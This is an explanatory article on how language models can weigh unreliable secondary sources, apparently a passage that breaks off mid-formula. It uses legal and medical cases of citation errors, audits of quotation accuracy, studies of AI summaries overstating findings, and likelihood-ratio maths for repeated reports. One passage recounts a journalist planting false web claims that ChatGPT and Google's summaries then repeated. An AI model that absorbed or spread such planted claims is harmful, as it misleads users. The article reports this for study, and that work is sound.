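# Teaching language models to weigh unreliable secondary sources

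## Primary and secondary sources in training data

Large language models get most of their information about the world from text, and much of that text is second-hand, such as a blog post describing a statute or a news story describing a clinical trial. Some of these descriptions are wrong, and a model that gives every sentence equal weight will repeat the errors. Source weighing is the problem of determining how much weight a model should give a statement based on its source, and how developers can train or equip a model to do this. It combines the evaluation of testimony, an old subject, with newer work on training data and search. Law is a good test case because courts and legislatures publish texts that settle what the rule is.

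### The Pennsylvania disclosure rule

In 2026 a lawyer searched Google for "Pennsylvania AI disclosure lawyers" and saw an AI-written summary that listed mandatory disclosure of generative AI in court filings among the state's key developments. Joe Patrice described the episode in Above the Law's *Google’s AI Summary Invents State Ethics Rules*. Adding "August 2024" to the search produced the firmer answer that, as of that month, "Pennsylvania mandates explicit disclosure of AI use in all court submissions".

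Pennsylvania had no such statewide rule. Brian Alenduff, a consultant who maintains a tracker of legal AI rules, investigated the claim and believes it began with Paxton, a company that sells an AI assistant to lawyers. Google listed a Paxton post among its sources. In three short sentences, Paxton's *2025 State Bar Guidance on Legal AI* (2025) lists a disclosure mandate for Pennsylvania, calls transparency a filing requirement and gives August 2024 as the date. Paxton cited no source for any of it. Ten consecutive words of the entry match Google's answer, which is better evidence of the origin than the date alone. A second site, Twinladder, also carried Paxton's language. Patrice left open whether Twinladder took it from Google or Google treated Twinladder's page as confirmation.

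Pennsylvania did have an ethics opinion, Joint Formal Opinion 2024-200, published as the Pennsylvania Bar Association and Philadelphia Bar Association's *Ethical Issues Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The associations wrote that lawyers "should be transparent with clients, colleagues, and the courts" about their use of AI tools. That is weaker than the "must" they used in the same list of conclusions for ensuring that AI-generated content is accurate and keeping client information confidential. They prescribed no form or certificate for disclosure to courts, and they closed by noting that the opinion is "advisory only" and binds neither the state's Disciplinary Board nor any court. The date does not fit either, since the associations issued the opinion on May 22, 2024, according to Tort Talk's *Pennsylvania Bar Association and Philadelphia Bar Association Issue a Joint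 Formal Opinion* (2024), a lawyer's blog post that also reported the caveat correctly.

The August 2024 date does match a different event. On August 19, 2024, federal judge Karoline Mehalchick ordered any party before her who used generative AI to name the tool, identify the passages it wrote and certify that a person had checked them, according to Tort Talk's *Judge Karoline Mehalchick of Middle District Federal Court Issues Novel Civil Practice* (2024). Paxton may have described this one judge's order as a rule for the whole state, which would explain the date, but nobody has established that.

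Several courts in the state had their own rules, which made the false claim easy to believe. The law firm Ropes & Gray keeps a judge-by-judge table, which by December 2025 listed several federal judges who required disclosure and others who had only warned or fined people over bad citations. Butler County's state trial court began requiring an affidavit with every filing on October 21, 2024. Butler County Court of Common Pleas' *Affidavit Regarding Generative Artificial Intelligence* lets the signer attest either that AI drafted nothing or that a person checked whatever AI drafted, so a lawyer can sign it truthfully without revealing which. Lancaster County Court of Common Pleas' *Affidavit Regarding Generative Artificial Intelligence* includes a question about whether the filer used AI. Westmoreland County posted an affidavit requirement on its website in March 2026, but Evans Legal's *Westmoreland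 Co. Order for Generative AI* found no sign that the county had published the order in the state's official bulletin, which seems necessary for it to take effect.

Pennsylvania's supreme court adopted an interim AI policy in September 2025. The policy covers judges and court personnel but not lawyers, according to the Unified Judicial System of Pennsylvania's *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee* page. A committee advising the court then proposed a statewide rule that would require filers who use AI to certify that they had reviewed the output. Altoona Mirror's *State may require court filers to verify AI citations* (2026) reported in early November that the public had until November 24 to comment, after which the proposal could go to the justices for a vote. If they adopt it, the answer "Pennsylvania has no statewide rule" will be out of date, and a model that learned it from 2025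 documents will make the opposite error by denying that a rule exists.

### Source types and error types

A primary source is the text or record that a claim is about, such as a statute, a court opinion, a study report or a dataset. A secondary source describes, summarises or interprets a primary source. The same document can be either, depending on the claim. For example, the joint opinion is the primary source for what the two bar associations advise, but a secondary source for *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case in which lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. The associations misreported the penalty in that case, writing that the court fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 each, when the judge imposed a single $5,000 penalty that they owed jointly.

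Lawyers also use a narrower category, primary authority, for the texts that state the law itself: constitutions, statutes, regulations and court decisions. The joint opinion is not primary authority, so a model could quote the associations word for word and still mislead a lawyer by presenting their advice as law.

A propagated error is a false statement that a model repeats from its sources. A fabrication is a false statement or citation that the model produces without a source. The cases in the *Mata* brief were fabrications, since no reporter or database had ever contained them. Google's answer about Pennsylvania was a propagated error. If Google's system had read only the joint opinion and changed "should" to "must" itself, the same sentence would have been a fabrication.

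Fabricated sources and real but mistaken ones call for different checks. A lawyer who looks up a fabricated case will discover the error because the case can't be found. But someone who follows the link from Google's answer to Paxton's post finds a real page that fully supports the answer, and an automated test of whether the citation matches the claim would pass it too. The mistake shows up only when the answer is compared with the courts' own rules.

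Propagated errors can also be deliberate. In Above the Law, Patrice describes how the journalist Thomas Germain planted a false claim on a few web pages that he was a champion competitive hot dog eater, which ChatGPT and Google's summaries then repeated. Patrice's other example shows that propagated errors predate computers. An 1874 compilation of federal statutes dropped words from a civil rights law, and courts then relied on the shortened text.

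### How a false sentence reaches an answer

A language model learns to predict text from a collection of documents called a training corpus. Software splits each document into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes in a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The software then computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that did come next. The penalty is about 0.11 if that probability was 0.9 and about 2.3 if it was 0.1. Finally, the software adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, so that the penalty would be slightly smaller next time. Training repeats this over trillions of tokens.

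A small calculation shows what the procedure rewards. Suppose that a phrase about AI disclosure in Pennsylvania continues with "mandatory" in a share *q* of the documents that contain it and with "voluntary" in the rest. If the model gives "mandatory" the probability *p*, its average penalty is

−*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*),

which is smallest when *p* = *q*. The formula has no term for truth and none for the standing of the author. Three careless blog posts count for more than one accurate guide, unless something in the surrounding text allows the model to tell the two kinds of document apart. Real corpora offer many such cues, and how far models use them is an empirical matter.

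Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its trained weights, without looking anything up. The weights contain no index of which document each fact came from. When a model answers from its weights and cites a source, it must also predict the citation, which is one way fabricated citations arise.

With retrieval, a search system turns the question into a query, ranks the pages in its index, and adds the text of the top few to the model's input. The model still predicts its answer, but it can now use documents newer than its training data, and the reader can see links. Much of the weighing of sources also moves into the ranking, because a page that the search system leaves out can't correct errors in the model's answer.

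In the Pennsylvania case, the model probably found Paxton's post through retrieval, since Google displayed it as a source, though the post could also have been in the training corpus. An article in the JOLT Digest, an online publication of Harvard's law and technology journal, suggests why Google might favor such a post. It describes legal questions that law firms' websites answered correctly, often in more detail than other sites, but for which Google's AI Overview frequently cited pages that stated the rule more briefly and directly. Paxton's entry was short and direct, while the bar associations put their sentence on transparency last in a list of twelve conclusions, on page sixteen.

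### What training corpora contain

There is little evidence that secondary text far outweighs primary text in training data. Leading developers mostly keep the composition of their corpora private, so the available figures come from builders who documented theirs. Gao, Biderman, Black and colleagues (2020) assembled *The Pile* from 22 datasets for open research. Touvron, Lavril, Izacard and colleagues (2023) reported the training mixture for *LLaMA*, Meta's first model of that name. Soldaini, Kinney, Bhagia and colleagues (2024) released *Dolma*, a corpus of about three trillion tokens.

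| Type of text | Gao and colleagues | Touvron and colleagues | Soldaini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| General web pages | 28% | 82% | 81% |
| Research papers | 23% | 2.5% | 2.3% |
| Court opinions | 6.1% | no separate figure | no separate figure |
| Encyclopedias | 1.5% | 4.5% | 0.1% |
| Statutes | no separate figure | no separate figure | no separate figure |

The first two columns give shares of the training mixture, and the third gives shares of tokens. In the training mixtures, the builders repeated some datasets to give them more weight. The research-paper figure for *The Pile* covers its two large archives of full papers, and the encyclopedia figure for *Dolma* includes a small amount of textbook material. Code, books and forum posts make up most of the rest.

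Whether the premise holds therefore depends on the training mixture. Court opinions and full research papers together made up almost 30% of *The Pile*, while in the later two mixtures general web pages outweighed everything else. But web pages can also be primary sources. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap, Marasović and colleagues (2021) found that the site contributing the most text to C4, a widely used web crawl, was Google's archive of patents, which are primary documents. Court opinions and research papers, in turn, contain secondary material, because judges summarise earlier cases at length and scientists open their papers by describing other people's results. Nobody has published a count that sorts a large corpus into original text and commentary, for law or any other field, and the share of statutes in the web portion is also unknown.

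An overall ratio of primary to secondary sources would not settle much, because a given answer depends on the mix of documents on that one point. The mix was unusual for the Pennsylvania question because courts do not publish notices of rules they have not made. A model restricted to primary authority would have found scattered orders from individual courts and no statement that the state lacked a general rule. Secondary sources stated the correct answer directly, among them Montgomery McCracken's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Legal Practice*, a law firm's guide with the words "No statewide AI disclosure rule exists".

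### When the secondary source is the better guide

Medicine has the best-developed version of this argument. A single study can be unusual by chance or flawed in design, and someone who reads only that study can't tell. In *Contradicted and Initially Stronger Effects in Highly Cited Clinical Research*, Ioannidis (2005) checked 45 highly cited studies that had reported an effective treatment against any later research that was larger or better controlled. The later work contradicted seven of them and found weaker effects for another seven. A systematic review guards against this problem. Reviewers search for every study on a question under a protocol fixed in advance, judge the quality of each, and often combine the results, giving more weight to the more precise ones. If four equally precise trials find no change and a fifth finds a drop of 20 points, the pooled estimate is a drop of 4. A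 model that had learned only the fifth trial would report a drop of 20 and could cite a primary source for it. However, the pooled estimate leaves out trials that were never published.

In law, a primary source can become outdated even though its text stays the same. The 1973 opinion in *Roe v. Wade* still contains the holding that the US Constitution protects a right to abortion, but the Supreme Court overruled that holding in 2022 in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*. Lawyers learn of such changes from citators. The two main American ones, Shepard's and KeyCite, list the later decisions that cite an opinion and flag those that reversed, overruled or limited it. A model that simply prefers primary text could quote *Roe* perfectly and still get the current law wrong.

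Under Wikipedia's rule against original research, editors should base articles mainly on reliable secondary sources and use primary ones with care, for plain facts that any educated reader could confirm. The reasoning is that a primary text usually needs interpreting, and that an anonymous volunteer's interpretation is worth less than a published one that others can inspect. For medical articles, Wikipedia advises editors to prefer reviews to single studies, because so many early findings fail to hold up. These policies depend on editors judging correctly which secondary sources are reliable, since posts like Paxton's are secondary sources too.

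The citator's flag and Paxton's entry both summarize the law in one line, but Paxton's entry cites no source, while the flag is based on a search of later decisions and names the one responsible. A lawyer who doubts the flag can therefore read *Dobbs*. Even a careful secondary source can make mistakes when its author has not surveyed the field. Tort Talk described Judge Mehalchick's order accurately but suggested that it was possibly the first of its kind from any court in Pennsylvania. The table from Ropes & Gray lists a similar requirement from another federal judge in the state ten months earlier.

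A fixed preference for primary or secondary sources therefore fails, and weighing them correctly takes several steps. Researchers first have to measure how often secondary accounts misstate what they describe. They can use those error rates to work out how much to trust a report, including one that several sites repeat, and compare the result with what models do when documents disagree. Developers can then filter the training data or label each document with its source, and have the model compare documents, trace claims to their origin and state its confidence when it answers. The last step is to test the model on questions that a statute or court opinion can settle.

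## How often secondary accounts misstate their sources

The direct way to measure how often secondary accounts misstate their sources is to compare a sample of their claims with the originals. Medical researchers have audited their own journals this way since the 1980s, so most of the available error rates come from medicine.

### How an audit works

An auditor first chooses a set of documents, such as law firms' web pages about court rules, and draws a random sample of the claims in them that cite a source. The auditor then finds the original for each claim and the passage that bears on it. Two readers code the claim separately, without seeing each other's answers:

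- *Supported*: the original contains what the claim attributes to it.
- *Partly supported*: the original backs the core of the claim, but the claim changes a detail, drops a condition or sounds more certain.
- *Contradicted*: the original is incompatible with the claim.
- *Untraceable*: the readers can't find the original, or it contains nothing on the point.

Suppose the readers check 200 claims and, after discussing their differences, put 40 of them in the last three categories. The error rate is 40/200, or 20%. Another sample would have given a slightly different figure, so the auditor also reports a 95% interval:

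*p* ± 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = 0.20 ± 1.96 √(0.20 × 0.80/200) = 0.20 ± 0.055,

or about 14.5% to 25.5%. Over many random samples, intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate about 95% of the time. Halving the width takes four times as many claims.

The formula treats each claim as independent, but a careless author tends to make several mistakes. If the 200 claims came from 20 pages, ten from each, even a correlation of 0.1 between errors on the same page would multiply the margin of error by √(1 + 9 × 0.1), or 1.38, and widen the interval to about 12% to 28%.

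The auditor also reports how well the readers agreed before their discussion. Two people who each mark most claims as supported will often agree by chance, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If each reader marks 40 of the 200 claims as errors, they would agree by chance on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68% of claims. If they actually agree on 92%, kappa is (0.92 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.75. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

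An error rate based on one reader's judgment may mostly reflect how strict that reader is. In a study by Colder Carras, Qureshi and colleagues (2026), *Using Large Language Models to Summarize Evidence in Biomedical Articles*, two specialists separately checked the same 45 research summaries written by three versions of ChatGPT. One found errors in 36% of the summaries and the other in 64%, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.43.

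An audit like this covers only claims that cite a source. Paxton's entry on Pennsylvania cited nothing, so it could not have been in the sample. To catch such cases, an auditor has to sample all factual claims and put the uncited ones in a separate category.

### Error rates in medical journals

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) pooled 46 audits covering about 32,000 quotations. In this literature, a quotation is any claim that an author attributes to a source, whether or not it uses the source's words. In a major error, the source does not support the claim at all. For example, some authors wrote that immediate memory span is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, and cited sources that never mentioned the syndrome. A minor error does not affect the main point, as when an author wrote of "42 patients" but the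 source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

The new estimates are well below those the same two researchers, Jergas and Baethge, published ten years earlier in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (2015).

| | Jergas and Baethge, 2015 | Baethge and Jergas, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Audits pooled | 28 | 46 |
| All errors | 25.4% | 16.9% |
| Major errors | 11.9% | 8.0% |
| Minor errors | 11.5% | 7.8% |

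The drop comes from a change in how errors were counted, not from authors becoming more careful. Many audits had reported only how many references they checked, but an article often cites the same reference for several claims. In 2025 the researchers therefore converted references into quotations, using the average of 1.56 quotations per reference from audits that had counted both. This turns 40 errors in 200 references into 40 errors in 312 quotations, lowering the rate from 20% to 12.8%. They recalculated the 28 older audits in the same way and got 17.0%, almost identical to the new figure. They found no trend in error rates across four decades.

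The conversion may understate the error rate, because auditors who checked only one quotation per reference would have missed any errors in the others. The estimated rate was 21.5% in the 24 audits that needed no conversion and 12.7% in the 22 that did. One wrong quotation in six is therefore a conservative estimate for medical journals.

The average also combines very different results. Baethge and Jergas calculated that a new audit could plausibly find an error rate anywhere from 5% to 46%. Journals with a higher impact factor (a measure of how often other articles cite them) had only slightly lower error rates. Counts of major errors are more reliable than counts of minor ones. Kappa averaged 0.73 in the seven audits that reported it, but the one audit in the 2015 review that calculated it separately for minor errors got only 0.26.

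Some of the errors are in attribution. About 5% of quotations were secondary, meaning that an author cited a review for a finding from another study. Many auditors count these as errors even when the finding is correct. A model that learned a correct finding from such an article would attribute it to the wrong source.

Audits in other fields are fewer. *MyCites*, a proposal for marking inaccurate citations, describes a study of 306 citations in ecology. The cited article gave no support in 7.2% of cases and was ambiguous in another 11.1%. The medical reviews excluded studies of quotations on the web, so they offer no estimate for web pages, which make up most of many training corpora. Most blog posts appear without the editing and peer review that journal articles go through, so their error rate could well be higher.

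### How citations spread an error

Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced a claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, through the medical literature. The claim was that β amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, also builds up in patients' muscle fibres and injures them. Greenberg found 242 papers that discussed the claim, linked by 675 citations.

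He compared ten papers that contained original data. Four supported the claim, but all four came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. The other six weakened or contradicted it. For instance, three independent laboratories had examined a total of 35 patients and found no affected muscle fibres in 28 of them. Yet 94% of later citations to these ten papers went to the four supportive ones.

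Some authors also misdescribed what they cited. One study had found no β amyloid in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two, yet three later papers cited it as confirmation. Later papers also stated some claims more confidently than their sources had. Researchers had suggested that amyloid deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later paper citing them stated as fact that the deposits come first. Authors gave 37 citations for this claim about timing, nine of them to papers that did not address the subject.

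The belief spread mostly through review articles. Greenberg counted citation paths, the chains that lead from one paper to the next, and found that 95% of them passed through four reviews by a single research group. His total of more than 220,000 supportive paths exaggerates the growth of the belief, because the number of possible paths multiplies quickly as a network gets denser. The lopsided split of citations among the ten data papers is stronger evidence.

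Other researchers later applied his method to surgery that removes lung tumours after bowel cancer. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a similar network, in which an article questioning the operation received only two citations. Because both claims were hand-picked, they can't show how common the pattern is.

A better-known case began in 1980 with a five-sentence letter to the New England Journal of Medicine. Jane Porter and Hershel Jick had searched the records of 39,946 hospital patients, 11,882 of whom had received at least one opioid. They found four well-documented cases of addiction among patients with no history of it. They concluded that in hospitals "addiction is rare in medical patients with no history of addiction", which Consumerist reprinted in *These 101 Words May Have Pushed Opioids Into Dangerous Popularity* (2017). Their letter contained no evidence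 about people who take opioids at home for months or years.

In 2017 Pamela Leung and colleagues at the University of Toronto examined all 608 citations of the letter that they could find, with two reviewers judging each one. According to *Inverse*, 439 citations used the letter to support the safety of opioid prescriptions. According to *The Washington Times* (2017), 491 left out that the patients were in hospital. These figures add up to 930, so at least 322 of the 608 citations did both. One author, quoted by CBS News, wrote that pain patients without a history of abuse were "literally at no risk for addiction". The *Inverse* article also misstates the letter, summarizing it as a finding about people with chronic pain.

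According to WNYC's *Doctor Who Wrote 1980 Letter On Painkillers*, Leung and colleagues believe these citations contributed to the opioid crisis in North America by easing doctors' worries about addiction. Citations increased after the long-acting opioid OxyContin came on the market in 1995, but counting them can't separate the letter's influence from that of the drug's marketing.

### A headnote and a missing clause

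Law has official texts to check against, but errors have entered the official record too. In *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* (1886), a tax dispute, the railroad argued that the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection for every "person" covered corporations. The US Supreme Court ruled for the railroad on a narrower point about how the state had assessed its property. But Bancroft Davis, the official who published the Court's decisions, wrote in a headnote, a summary printed above the opinion, that corporations are persons under the amendment. He also recorded Chief Justice Morrison Waite saying so at oral argument.

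Reclaim Democracy's *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* (2012), a page from a group that campaigns against corporate personhood, notes that the justices issued no written opinion on the question. Constitutional Accountability Center's *Corporate Accountability* points out that Davis had once been president of a railway company. The remark seems to have been real, but it was wrong to present it as part of the decision.

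Three years later, in *Minneapolis & St. Louis Railway v. Beckwith*, the Court cited *Santa Clara* as having settled the matter, and the proposition became law. A model's answer that the Fourteenth Amendment protects corporations is therefore correct today, but if the answer adds that the *Santa Clara* opinion decided this, it repeats a nearly 140-year-old error that the Supreme Court itself has made.

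The other case concerns Section 1983, the federal statute under which people sue state and local officials for violating their constitutional rights. When Congress passed it in 1871, it included a clause making officials liable regardless of any state law, "custom, or usage of the State to the contrary". That clause is missing from the Revised Statutes of 1874, the first official compilation of federal law, and from the statute today. In *Pierson v. Ray* (1967), the Supreme Court gave officials a good-faith defence from state common law, which is law developed by judges. This defence grew into qualified immunity, the doctrine that now blocks many of these suits.

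Reinert (2023) argued in *Qualified Immunity's Flawed Foundation* that the missing words had ruled out this kind of defence, and that the government's reviser had left them out for unknown reasons. Judge Don Willett of the Fifth Circuit took up the argument in a court opinion that same year, and the Cato Institute called the omission an unauthorised change to the law Congress had enacted.

The omission may not matter legally. The law professor William Baude pointed out on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy that courts sometimes disregard a mistaken revision and sometimes follow the revised text. One argument for following the revised text is that Congress enacted the Revised Statutes as law and repealed the original acts. On that view, the shorter version is the primary authority even if the reviser shortened it by mistake.

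In *Section 1983 (Still) Displaces Qualified Immunity*, Jaicomo and Nelson (2026) argue that the revisers, who had to condense seventeen volumes of statutes into one, deliberately cut the clause to save space because it only reinforced what the rest of the sentence already required. The revisers cut nearly identical clauses from two neighbouring statutes, and the Supreme Court later called one of those omissions immaterial. Congress also spent a year reversing revisions that might have changed the law, and did not reverse this one. Jaicomo and Nelson conclude that Section 1983 rules out qualified immunity with or without the clause. They have a stake in that conclusion, since they work for the Institute for Justice, where Jaicomo leads a project on immunity.

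They also corrected two details in the story of the "lost" clause. Congress had hired a team of three lawyers for the 1874 revision, not a single reviser as Reinert and the Cato Institute had said. At least eleven majority opinions of the Supreme Court had quoted or discussed the clause, so judges had not entirely forgotten it.

If a web page gave the shorter text of Section 1983, an auditor would mark it as supported when comparing it with the current code but would find words missing when comparing it with the act of 1871. The right comparison depends on the legal question at issue, so auditors can't determine it from the audit procedure.

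### AI-written summaries of research

Language models now write many secondary accounts, and developers may collect the ones posted online as training data for later models. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected ten models' summaries of scientific abstracts and articles, 4,900 in total. They looked for three ways of broadening a conclusion: applying a result to a whole category instead of the people studied, changing the past tense to the present, and turning a finding into a recommendation.

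In one case, researchers concluded that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Meta's Llama 3.3 described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. This description omitted the dose, the comparison with a placebo and the 26-week period.

Summaries by DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 contained broad conclusions more often than the originals did, by 26 to 73 percentage points depending on the model and the prompt. Summaries by Anthropic's Claude models were closest to the originals, with differences of −1 to 20 points. Instructing the models to avoid inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion.

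Peters and Chin-Yee also compared summaries by three AI systems with summaries of the same 100 medical articles that experts had written for a physicians' newsletter. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries as in the experts'. In their abstract, Peters and Chin-Yee describe this as "nearly five times more likely", which overstates the difference. If 40% of the experts' summaries had contained a broad conclusion, the odds would be 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. Odds 4.85 times as high would be 3.2, which corresponds to 76% of the AI summaries, less than double the experts' share.

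Some of the cases the researchers counted would not mislead a reader. For example, one original paper reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more of a certain kind of irregular heartbeat. The researchers counted the summary as too broad because it said that coffee "does not significantly increase" them. They measured departures from the original wording and did not judge whether the evidence justified the broader claim.

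Tests published in 2026 cover newer models and measure different things. Outright false statements have become rare in at least one task. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on questions about papers on microbes and cancer. It found no fabrications or distortions in 75 answers from each model, although both left out information. That result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 4% for each model. Two smaller models made a few errors, and some of GPT-5 Nano's changed the assessment of how strong a paper's evidence was.

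Shifts in certainty are much more common. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five models, most of them small and cheap, to reword single sentences without changing the meaning. When the models paraphrased scientific findings, the expressed certainty changed in 38% to 64% of cases. When they rewrote the findings as news, the figure reached 75% for two models. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. In one example, a radiologist named a lung disease as a possible explanation for a finding, and the model's version attributed the finding to the disease without qualification.

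The shifts can also accumulate. When Claude Haiku 4.5 repeatedly paraphrased sentences from radiology reports, it had raised the certainty of 20% of them after one paraphrase and 40% after five. These figures depend on the judgments of another model, GPT-5.4 mini. Its verdicts matched the average human opinion better than a typical individual's did, but the 129 people who rated sentences for comparison agreed with one another only weakly.

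People also rate summaries by stronger models as less faithful than human ones. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), raters compared human summaries with those by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two other large models, without knowing which was which. On a five-point scale, the human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness and faithfulness to the original. GPT-5.4 and Claude scored higher than humans for coherence, so a reader who judges a summary by how well it reads may choose the less faithful one.

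One reason for the overstatement may be how models interpret unqualified claims. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, showed people and models sentences such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", along with more cautious versions. Laypeople rated the unqualified sentences as more credible and more widely applicable than most scientists did, and ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated them higher still. If models weigh documents the same way, a secondary source could gain credibility by dropping the caveats of the study it describes.

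### Errors that a spot check misses

Checking only that the cited page exists and discusses the same subject would not catch most authors who misused the 1980 letter, because Porter and Jick did write that addiction was rare. To catch a dropped qualification, readers need to answer fixed questions about each claim, such as who took part in the study, in what setting and for how long. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes six questions about certainty that would fit on a coding sheet. One is whether a summary leaves out hedges such as "may" or "suggests", and another is whether it presents a hypothesis as an established fact.

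A model that knows a paper only from its abstract or a blog post may miss the paper's caveats. This risk prompted *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026). Auditors also need the full original, because they can miss the same caveats if they check claims against abstracts alone.

Selective citation is harder to detect, because every citation can be accurate. An author who cited only the four supportive papers on β amyloid could describe each one accurately and still mislead readers about the evidence. To find the error, a reader has to search for the studies the author left out.

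Finally, an article that correctly quotes a false result counts as accurate in the audit. The error rates from medical journals therefore measure how often authors misreport what they read, and the share of false statements could be higher or lower than these rates.

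## Calculating how much weight repeated reports deserve

A reader can use an audited error rate to judge how far to trust a single report. When several websites carry the same claim, the reader also has to consider whether they arrived at it separately. Given the reliability of each report and the dependence between them, the reader can use probability theory to calculate exactly how confident to be. That answer can serve as a standard for judging language models.

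### Odds and likelihood ratios

The odds of a statement are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 75% means odds of 3 to 1. A new report multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of getting that report if the statement is true divided by the probability of getting it if the statement is false:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio.

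Suppose a source answers yes-or-no questions correctly with probability *r*, whichever answer is right. It says yes with probability *r* when the true answer is yes and 1 − *r* when the true answer is no, so the likelihood ratio of its "yes" is *r*/(1 − *r*). A reliability of 0.5 gives a ratio of 1, which leaves the odds unchanged, while 0.65 gives 1.86 and 0.95 gives 19. Baethge and Jergas estimate that 16.9% of quotations in medical journals are wrong, which would correspond to a ratio of about 5 if every misquotation reversed the original finding.

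When two sources err independently, the probability that both report a claim is the product of their separate probabilities, so their likelihood ratios multiply. Once the first source has reported a claim, a word-for-word copy will repeat it whether or not the claim is true, so the copy has a likelihood ratio of 1 and adds no evidence.

Consider the question of whether a certain court requires lawyers to disclose their use of AI. A reader with no prior opinion starts from even odds. The court's order says yes, and the reader gives it a reliability of 0.95, because the court may have amended it since or the reader may have misunderstood it. Ten web summaries, each with a reliability of 0.65, say no. If the ten are independent, the odds of yes are

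19 / 1.857¹⁰ = 19/488 = 0.039,

or a probability of about 4%. If all ten copied one original, they count once, and the odds are 19/1.857 = 10.2, or about 91%. The documents are the same in both cases, and only the assumption about copying has changed.

In this calculation, the primary text differs from the summaries only in being more reliable, so five independent summaries are enough to outweigh it. That would be right if, for example, five lawyers had each phoned the court and learned that the judge had withdrawn the order.

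### What a second believer adds

Philosophers have debated the same problem in terms of experts and their followers. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked whether a novice should side with the greater number when experts disagree. He described a guru whose followers accept whatever the guru believes, and a rumour that a listener hears from four people who all got it from the same source. The extra voices seem to add nothing in either case.

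His proof extends the likelihood ratio to a second believer. If X and Y both believe a hypothesis H, the ratio for their two beliefs together is

When two sources, X and Y, both believe a claim H, their combined weight as evidence for H is the likelihood ratio: [P(X believes H | H) / P(X believes H | not H)] × [P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and not H)]. The first factor is how many times more likely X is to believe H if H is true than if it is false. The second factor is the same ratio for Y, given that X believes H. If Y repeats whatever X believes, whether or not it is true, the second factor is 1 and Y's report adds no weight.

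The vertical bar means "given that". The first fraction measures the evidence from X's belief alone, and the second measures what Y's belief adds. If Y blindly follows X, both probabilities in the second fraction are 1, so the fraction is 1.

This holds even if Y does not always follow X. If Y adopts 40% of X's opinions, and is no more likely to adopt the true ones than the false ones, the second fraction is still 1. Goldman called such a person a non-discriminating reflector. A website that repeats only some of another site's claims can therefore be worthless as confirmation, even though the two sites often differ.

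A second source's agreement counts only if that source is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when it is wrong. Goldman described two ways this can happen: the second source may have separate evidence, as a second eyewitness does, or may examine the first source's reasons and be prepared to reject them. For example, a blogger who looked for the court rule behind Paxton's entry on Pennsylvania, instead of just rewording the entry, would probably have dropped the claim.

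Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, agreed that going by the numbers is often a bad idea, but denied that non-independent opinions are worthless in general. He argued that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption and that the examples are unconvincing. The principle could fail, for example, if people tend to follow gurus with good records. A large following would then be some evidence that the guru is reliable, even though every follower's belief is a copy. Jennifer Lackey replied that someone who relies on another person's word can still watch for signs that it is mistaken, and that agreement deserves some weight if it has survived such monitoring. That would put the second fraction in Goldman's formula above 1.

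The philosopher Zach Barnett proposed asking whether agreement between thinkers was predictable. If a reader could have been certain in advance that two or more thinkers would reach the same conclusion, their shared belief deserves no more weight than the belief of one of them alone. The test suits web pages because a reader often knows that one site reposts another's material, even without knowing whether the material is accurate.

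### Reports that are partly dependent

Most real cases fall between independence and exact copying. For example, two blog posts may summarise the same law firm's newsletter but make separate mistakes.

The best-known formula for such cases applies to numerical estimates with normally distributed errors, which follow the familiar bell curve. Suppose *k* estimates have errors of the same variance σ², and any two errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is

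σ² [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ] / *k*.

An average of *n* independent estimates would have a variance of σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent sources:

*n* = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ].

If the errors in ten estimates have a correlation of 0.3 with one another, the ten are worth 2.7 independent estimates. Even an unlimited number would be worth only 1/0.3, or 3.3, because averaging removes the errors specific to each estimate but not the error they share.

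Reports that say only yes or no need a different calculation. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, used a model in which a source first forms its own view of the answer, which is correct with probability *a*. Each report from that source then passes on the view, but reverses it by mistake with probability *e*. The likelihood ratio for three reports that agree is

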